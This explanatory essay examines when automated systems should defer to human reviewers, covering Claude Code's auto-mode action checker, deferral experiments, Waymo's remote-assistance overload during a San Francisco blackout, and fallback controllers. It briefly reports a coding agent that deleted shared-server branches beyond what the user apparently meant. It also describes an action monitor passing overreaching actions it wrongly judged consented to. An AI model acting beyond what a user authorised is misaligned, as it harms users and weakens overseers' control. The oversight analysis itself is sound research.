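One bad answer from a remote agent might be a lapse. A larger study tested what happens when people answer the same kind of question repeatedly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems.

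Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two arrangements using 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The table below, calculated from the published counts, shows how the two sets of results overlap.

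| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on only six commands, but it suggests that human reviewers can be weakest on the cases they were added to catch.

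The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate didn't change. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer catches one for every 5,900 prompts at the early rate and one for every 20,000 at the later rate. Repetition is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it could also be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were those who had clicked fastest from the start.

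In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Approving by reflex may even be reasonable. If it takes 30 seconds to read a command properly and one in a thousand is dangerous, a developer has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. Asking too often can also lead users to remove the human check altogether. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

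Hospitals have a similar problem, called alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may start to dismiss all of them, including the few that matter. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that this has happened, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't, because most of the warnings may deserve to be dismissed. A better test, which Anthropic's experiment applied to commands, is to measure whether people catch a smaller share of the important warnings as the total number of warnings grows.

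The testers in this experiment were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted it, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting the product that did better. And because the commands were clearly dangerous, the experiment measured whether people notice obvious danger, not how well they judge a case that the rules leave open.

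An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, suggests that the automated check is weaker there. When it let through real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) may or may not have agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

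### Telling people that the system has deferred

The cases that a system hands over are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that checked photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti for animals and deferred to people when it was unsure. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time on a broad sample of the photographs. On 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 198 online participants who were shown nothing about the model were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups were different people, and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, but the gap is still very large.

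Bondi and colleagues then found that telling participants the model had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised their accuracy to 61.9%. The researchers think people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture. When participants saw the prediction without a deferral message, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

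This difference arose because the same pictures tended to be hard for both people and the model. When the model was right, most participants already had the same answer, so showing them its prediction could change few answers. When it was wrong, participants were close to guessing and easier to mislead.

The researchers doubted that their results would carry over to other tasks, and a later medical experiment supports that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. A patient can have several at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three causes, right or wrong. For the other group, the system replaced its wrong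 predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong or would have deferred.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

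Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers" to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. If the system rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician may treat only the pneumonia. All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, so one line of instruction was apparently not enough. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had.

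The comparison with no AI is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference. The system was also unrealistically good at deferring, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

In the Serengeti experiment, the model either gave its one prediction or withheld it, while the hospital system withheld some predictions and showed others. That difference could explain why deferral helped in one study and did some harm in the other. Either way, an engineer can't calculate how well people and the system will do together from the system's record and the scores of people working alone.

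### Laws that rely on a human check

Governments often let officials use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that address such oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that officials be free to override the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

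Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Several experiments found that explanations meant to help people judge recommendations made them trust wrong ones more. Green also reports some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

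Most of this evidence concerns people who receive a recommendation on every case. A system that hands over only a few cases, without recommendations, might avoid some of these problems, so Green's evidence doesn't settle whether escalation works. His other argument applies more directly. He argues that a human check can make a faulty system look safe enough to use, and can shift the blame for its failures from the designers to the person who did the checking.

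The same could easily happen in the Austin case. The agent in Novi gave the wrong answer, but presumably didn't write the question or decide that a single "no" would release the car. According to Koopman, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused. That decision affected every school bus in the city, and a company or regulator could make it with more time and information than a remote agent has. Green proposes moving oversight to this level. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human checks work, and get public approval of the justification.

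### When the system is the better judge

On some tasks, the machine makes far fewer mistakes than the people who review its work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

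The system and the physicians had to ask for the information they needed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model with access to the full case file then answers specific questions and reports test results, but refuses vague requests. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

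By the threshold for a reviewer who makes mistakes, MAI-DxO should hand a difficult case to physicians like these only when its own chance of being right is below 36%, even if their time is free. Picking out such cases is hard in practice. Say the system flags 20 cases in every 100, and it would have been wrong on 12 of them and right on 8. This is quite good flagging, since the system is wrong on only 17% of all cases. If the physicians solve 36% of the flagged cases, they get about 7 right where the system would have got 8, so the total falls from 83 to about 82 after they have worked through 20 difficult cases. If the system flagged exactly the 17 cases it gets wrong, the physicians would solve about 6 of them, and only if those cases are no harder for them than the rest.

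These figures exaggerate the system's advantage over a hospital. EconoTimes points out that the study compared it with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science* that has already used real emergency cases from that hospital, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

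As systems improve, there is less reason to ask a person for the sake of accuracy, and for some diagnoses there may already be none. But some decisions belong to a person however accurate the system is. Suppose a system correctly identifies a tumour, and an operation would probably lengthen the patient's life but might damage her voice. A singer and an accountant could reasonably choose differently, and the patient has the final word because it is her voice. A good design would leave the diagnosis to the doctor or the system, whichever is more accurate, and let the patient decide about the operation.

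By this test, accuracy was the only reason to ask the question in Austin. Texas law already specified what drivers must do, so the remote agent had no choice to make on anyone's behalf. If the car's sensors can recognise a loading bus better than a person looking at a screen, the car shouldn't ask.

Fatigue can undermine a person's authority when they do have a choice to make. A developer who approves the fiftieth command without reading it hasn't really made the decision, though they had the right to. Much the same is true of a council that approves whatever its gate proposes.

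### Which changes to the questions have evidence behind them

Asking fewer questions is the remedy with the most direct support, because the testers refused less often as prompts accumulated. It can't be the whole remedy, because even early in a session they let through about five dangerous commands in six. The experiment also didn't compare people given few prompts with people given many. Filtering can at least save a lot of time. Bondi and colleagues estimated that if their model handed over 1% of the Serengeti pictures, a month's reviewing would fall from about 302 hours to 3. Asking less often also helps prevent backlogs and makes a system less exposed to connection delays.

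A system can also ask about larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts. People probably read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one over a matter of taste. The 39% therefore doesn't show that people catch more dangerous mistakes this way. A plan can also leave out risky details. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that listed every deletion would have let the user see the difference.

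The evidence on giving reviewers more context is mixed, and the effect seems to depend largely on the kind of context. The off-switch games showed that a person can decide better after learning what the machine has observed, whereas the Serengeti participants did worse when they learned what the machine had concluded. For the same reason, explanations that mainly argue for a recommendation may do harm. A sensible compromise is to send the observations, say what will happen after each possible answer, and withhold the system's guess until the reviewer has replied. In Austin, the agent could have received a few seconds of video with the question "Should the car wait or go?" and a third option, "I can't tell", that kept the car where it was. This seems likely to work better than the original question, but it would need to be tested on remote agents.

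A company can run such a test during normal work by mixing in recorded scenes whose right answers it already knows. It could then measure the error rate for each kind of question and see whether the rate rises towards the end of a shift. Unsettled cases have no known answers, so for those a company could check whether reviewers notice a deliberate error in the facts they receive, or whether two reviewers with the same material reach the same decision. If reviewers often disagree, the outcome depends on who is on duty, and someone who can decide for everyone should probably settle the question.

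## What happens when more cases arrive than people can review?

A reviewer who answers every question well can still answer too late. Cases wait longer as the reviewer nears full capacity, where even a little extra work adds a lot of delay.

### Delay near full capacity

Suppose one warden reviews cases for several park gates and handles 60 an hour on average. Arrivals and review times both vary at random, and the warden takes cases in order. If the warden is busy for a share ρ of the time, the standard formula for such a queue gives a mean wait before review, in minutes, of

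$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

| Cases an hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| More than 60 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 54 to 57 cases an hour adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Random arrivals come in clusters with gaps between them, and the warden can't use the gaps to work on cases that haven't arrived. The warden has to clear each backlog in spare time afterwards, and 57 cases an hour leave only three spare minutes per hour.

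When more than 60 cases arrive an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts, and clearing it can take much longer than the surge itself. If 90 cases arrive in one hour, about 30 are left over. If arrivals then fall back to 54 an hour, the warden can reduce the backlog by only six cases an hour and needs about five hours to clear it.

If every review took exactly one minute, the waits in the table would be half as long. Having reviewers share one queue helps much more. With 70 reviewers, each busy 95% of the time, the mean wait would be about 10 seconds instead of 19 minutes, because one of them would finish a review about every second. But this works only if cases arrive independently.

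### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car might also request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to proceed, and would then wait for the answer.

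Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and agents answered more slowly. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

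Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some stops resulted from congestion or erratic drivers rather than dark traffic signals, and that others were routine, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. This count therefore doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

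*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same event had overloaded the hotline, which was in effect a second queue. The city also received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, though the large majority had nothing to do with automated vehicles.

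A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

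Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. This could be because the backlog outlasted the surge, or because cars still had to cross dark junctions on their way back to the depots.

### How many agents Waymo had

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may well be enough on an ordinary day. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo said that an agent typically spends only seconds on a request, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The confirmation requests during the blackout were more demanding because the cars waited for the answers.

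*Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had taken 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes. The day's total was therefore probably manageable, and the problem was that so many requests arrived at once. This estimate is rough because the agents also serve other cities and can each answer only the request types they are certified for.

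Outsiders can't calculate how close the remote staff were to full capacity. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often these staff step in.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company may also have had a poor system for sorting, queuing and assigning requests, which can cause spiralling delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would produce. He also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answered requests in order of arrival might tell a car to go while the car blocking it was still waiting for an answer.

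### When every car asks at once

Waymo told the senator that it plans staffing using its records of requests by city and time of day, along with projections of trips and mileage. This method works well when cars need help independently of one another. If each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing an agent in any given minute, then 30 cars need one on average, and the number exceeds 45 less than 1% of the time, so 70 agents are plenty.

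Suppose a blackout affects 800 of the cars and raises their chance of needing an agent to 25%. About 200 of them then need an agent at the same time, plus about 22 cars elsewhere, for a total of three times the number of agents. One such hour in a year raises the yearly average number of cars needing an agent at once only from 30 to about 30.02, so a company that plans from averages would not notice it. Staffing for the peak would leave about 190 agents with nothing to do for the rest of the year.

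Simultaneous arrivals cause delay even when there is enough capacity overall. If 30 cases an hour reach the single warden at random times, the mean wait is one minute. If all 30 arrive on the hour, the first is reviewed immediately, the last waits about 29 minutes, and the mean wait is 14.5 minutes. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies this kind of analysis to a remote support centre for automated vehicles, and lists bursts of arrivals and dense platoons of vehicles as possible sources of large batches.

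A novel event is especially likely to produce a batch of requests for help, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. When one car can't handle a situation alone, others nearby will probably need help with it too. A blackout also slows traffic in a city of human drivers, but those drivers don't all request help from the same office.

### Waymo's fixes

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they make.

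The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and said it was adjusting them to its current scale. By the cost threshold, many of these requests were probably over-escalations all along, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals. An unnecessary request normally takes a few seconds of an agent's time, but during the blackout it also delayed every car behind it in the queue.

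Marking a region replaces hundreds of questions with one decision, which is probably right when the questions are nearly identical. But some intersections will be exceptions. According to Waymo, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout. When a car crosses more decisively, an agent has fewer chances to alert it that an officer is waving it back.

Waymo also changed how it deals with the city. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a March 2026 hearing the company described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for operational problems, but declined to say when it would have more capacity. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a Waymo representative admitted that the company had performed poorly and promised a line that is always open during large-scale events.

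The alert and the blackout regions both address dark traffic signals, but the next event to affect many cars may have nothing to do with signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused service in November when several cars could not get through flooded streets. Cars again got stuck in groups in both events, though neither report attributes this to a shortage of agents.

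Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey's office in a letter that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and can add staff, move requests to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Reducing the number of cars works whatever the cause of the requests, but it takes time, and cars that are already stuck still need help.

### Several agents and one person

The same shortage occurs on a smaller scale when one person supervises several AI agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each have one task and lack one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search past records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available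 only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, questions and answers.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the chance that the records contain the fact, and α is the chance that a search finds it when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

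With p at 60% and α at 50%, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain a fact the agent needs, and a single search will settle whether they do. An idle agent should search first. An agent with one unit of other work should send its question immediately and, if the person is free to answer, do that work, because searching first would delay it. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it gives a better overall result. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

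They also prove that no method of ranking questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available. Each period of delay costs 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact for task A and a 10% chance for task B, while only the person can supply the fact for task C. The table shows the expected total cost, depending on which question the person answers first.

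| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent question, first. Adding C reverses that order, although neither A nor B has changed. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and then both B and C will need the person. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, which leaves only C. A score calculated from each task alone therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

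An unsettled case is like task C because nobody has made a decision that a search of past records could find. While the case is waiting, the other agents have more reason to look for their own answers.

Calculating the best policy for a large group of tasks takes too long, because the number of possible situations multiplies with every task. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task i when it has the person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the person, the estimated cost of the whole group is

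$$\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}\left(V_{ij}-V_i-V_j\right)$$

The term in brackets is the extra delay cost from sharing the person. Suppose two agents have no other work and can't find the facts they need by searching, and their tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. In each period, the pairwise policy picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. Once no search can succeed, the policy's total cost is at most twice the optimum.

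In simulations of 864 groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than when agents always asked without searching and the person answered the most urgent question first. It was 29% lower than when each agent searched once before asking, and 31% lower than when agents asked in random order.

Most of this saving came from choosing well between searching and asking, rather than from accounting for other tasks that needed the same person. A policy that made the same choices but ignored the other tasks was only 1.24% above the optimum on average. Accounting for those tasks mattered more in larger groups, where the pairwise policy's advantage over the simpler one grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. In a test with language-model agents that chose suppliers, the advantage was 11% when searching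 was expensive and the person was rarely available, though the test covered only ten groups and the advantage varied widely among them. There was no advantage when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

The model assumes that answers are always correct and that agents never act on a guess. Of its assumptions, these are the two that tests of real agents and reviewers most clearly contradict. The designer also has to estimate how likely a search is to succeed, and for a new kind of task that estimate may be little better than a guess.

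### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

Some systems can release an answer without review when reviewers are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable's customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how far such a threshold should move. Their rule has the same form as Chow's, but the cost of a review now depends on the number of cases b already waiting. If M(b) is the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more case will cause, and $c_w$ is again the cost of a mistake, the system should hand over a case when the chance that its own answer is right is below

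$$1-\frac{M(b)}{c_w}$$

Suppose a mistake at the park gate is four times as bad as having the warden review a case. When the warden is free, the system refers a case if its confidence is below 75%. When a backlog makes each review twice as burdensome, that threshold falls to 50%. If the system has 60% confidence in its decision about a bicycle, it therefore calls the warden on a quiet morning but decides alone on a busy afternoon. The cases that miss review are the moderately doubtful ones that arrive at busy times. Once the queue is full, the system decides every new case itself, however doubtful.

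Guessing when every agent is busy makes sense if a late answer is worth little and a wrong one does limited harm. The same rule would be dangerous for a car that isn't sure whether it is facing a school bus, because every agent could be busy just when a wrong guess would do the most harm.

The system also has to learn how reliable it is, and it gets feedback only on the cases it sends to reviewers. If it becomes too confident about one kind of case, it stops sending those cases and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. A model's confidence can be a very poor guide to its accuracy. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A system that treated such agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy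 had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that limits each expert's workload and assigns cases within those limits. This keeps any one reviewer from being overloaded and helps prevent fatigue. But the method relies on earlier estimates of how often each expert errs, and the limits leave some cases to the machine even if an expert would have judged them better.

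### Choosing which cases to review

When there are too many doubtful cases to review, the most doubtful are not always the best ones to choose. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, rank cases by how much human attention is likely to help. Their triage score is the human reviewers' expected error minus the algorithm's. The algorithm takes the cases with the highest scores, and the reviewers divide the time saved among the rest.

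For example, if the gate is wrong about 45% of shapes after dark and the warden about 30%, reviewing 100 shapes prevents about 15 mistakes. If the gate is wrong about 40% of lorries and the warden about 10%, reviewing 100 lorries prevents about 30. The warden should therefore review the lorries first, even though the gate's confidence is lower for the shapes.

Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, and the algorithm alone on about 4%. When the algorithm read some of the photographs and several doctors read each of the others, the error rate fell to about 3.5%, with the same total number of human readings. The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of photographs that the triage score assigned to it most strongly.

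The gain would have been larger if the researchers had known each photograph's true chance of error instead of having to predict it. Triage misses the algorithm's errors on cases scored as easy. Like Chow's rule, it also does not account for who has the authority to decide.

Reviewers can also group similar cases and decide them together, or check a random sample of all the system's decisions. Suppose the council's gates handle 10,000 arrivals on a busy day and the warden has time to review 100. The arrivals include 300 bicycles, which the gates classify with low confidence. They also include 500 riders from the new riding school and ten unrelated one-off cases, all of which the gates misclassify with high confidence. The table shows roughly what the warden would see.

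| Method | Bicycles | Riders | One-off cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by expected benefit | 100 of 300 | None | None |
| Threshold that falls with the backlog | About 100, mostly at quiet times | None | None |
| One review for each group of similar arrivals | All 300, in one review | All 500, in one review | Few, if others hide them |
| Random sample of 100 | About 3 | About 5 | Usually none |

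Grouping saves the most time, but a single mistake affects every case in the group. If the warden errs 10% of the time and reviews 300 bicycles separately, about 30 decisions will be wrong. If the warden makes one decision for all 300, there is a 90% chance that none will be wrong and a 10% chance that all of them will be. For an unsettled question such as the status of bicycles, one decision at least treats every cyclist alike. Grouping can also hide unusual cases from the reviewer. If the program groups an army truck bound for the memorial with ordinary lorries, the warden will refuse the whole group without ever seeing the truck.

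A random sample wastes most of the warden's time on easy cases, and the warden sees them only after the gates have acted, unless the gates hold the sampled arrivals. But it doesn't rely on the program's confidence. A sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one rider, which would reveal a kind of mistake that triage would miss every day. Sampling also provides the missing feedback on cases the system never hands over. Even ten random reviews a day would have a 40% chance of including a rider on the first day and a 97% chance within a week, so the council could reserve ten of the warden's reviews for sampling and use the other 90 for triage.

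The one-off cases are much harder to find. A sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, and reviewers who find one learn little about the other nine. If a mistake could do permanent harm, a list of actions that always need approval is probably a safer way to catch such cases.

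## What should a system do when no answer can come in time?

Even a reviewer with no other cases waiting can answer too late. An answer comes in time only if the messages can travel, and a person can understand the case and decide, before harm occurs.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 metres a second when its sensors pick up an object 200 metres ahead that its software can't identify. The car will reach the object in 8 seconds, but stopping takes 62.5 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it has to start braking within 5.5 seconds. If a message takes 150 milliseconds each way, a remote agent has 5.2 seconds to look at the scene and answer, and if it takes 250 milliseconds, the agent has 5.0 seconds.

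Those are the median one-way delays that Waymo gave for its agents in the United States and abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares them with other companies' figures. May Mobility reported 100–140 milliseconds normally and 500 at worst. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Tesla and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave no figures. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucks are designed to stay safe even if nobody answers.

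The senator's office criticises Waymo because the delay in its connection to overseas agents is two-thirds longer than to domestic ones. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself. The overseas connection adds only a fifth of a second to a question and its answer. Waymo told the senator that a full response, including the agent's time to review and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, sending the messages takes 6% of the time with a domestic agent and 10% with an overseas one.

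Connection delay is therefore a poor guide to how soon a person will answer, and it can't show whether the answer will be right. The office asks whether an outdated picture contributed to the school bus error in Austin. A lag of a fraction of a second is unlikely to have caused the error, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

### Stopping

When a trip can't continue, driverless vehicles usually fall back on a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. A car that loses its connection or gets no answer looks for a place it can reach safely, slows down, leaves the traffic lane if it can, and stops. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Motional may send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely.

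This works only if the car can find and reach a safe place without the answer it was waiting for. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts that it always can. The doubt is reasonable, because a car often requests help when its software can't interpret the road ahead, and the same failure may prevent it from pulling over.

Stopping does harm when the car is in a fast lane or in the way of a fire crew, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Tesla's agents can take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and then drive it at up to 10. But both tools need a working connection and an available person, and a car may have stopped because it had neither.

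### Switching to a simpler controller

Control engineers have another fallback, called the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully, and a simple controller that engineers have verified for a narrow job, such as braking to a halt. A third component checks at short intervals whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check. If waiting until then would be too late, the component switches to the simple controller immediately.

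Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the checks are half a second apart, the car covers another 10 metres between them, so the system has to switch from its complex controller to the simple one at the first check with less than 50 metres of clear road left. Waiting for proof that the complex controller has failed could be fatal, because the car might have only 30 metres left by then.

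The check doesn't require anyone to identify what is unusual about the case, which helps with novel cases. But engineers must know in advance what the simple controller can do. On ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop, so switching at 50 metres is far too late. The simple controller also protects only what its specification covers, as with the verified park gate that keeps out an ambulance.

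In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar arrangement for automated vehicles. Their wider aim is to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Such a proof does not cover conditions that the model leaves out, so they add monitors that check the model's assumptions while the vehicle drives and start a backup system if those assumptions fail. The backup has a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings, and there can be several levels of backup.

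They also show how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for 10,000 steps is only about 37%. Nobody can measure ε for conditions that haven't occurred yet, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will change. The backup helps only if a monitor checks the assumption that fails and the backup's own assumptions still hold.

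Dalrymple also led the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA (2024) described its goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The agency has since revised the plan, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives the pace of frontier AI progress as one of two reasons. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of its teams have the task of defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. These languages could help engineers state exactly what a backup guarantees, but someone would still have to decide what the backup should do in each application.

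### Taking only reversible steps

A system can also keep working while it waits, as long as it takes only steps it can undo. The designer first has to classify the available actions as reversible or irreversible. The system then carries out reversible actions and stops when the next one would be irreversible.

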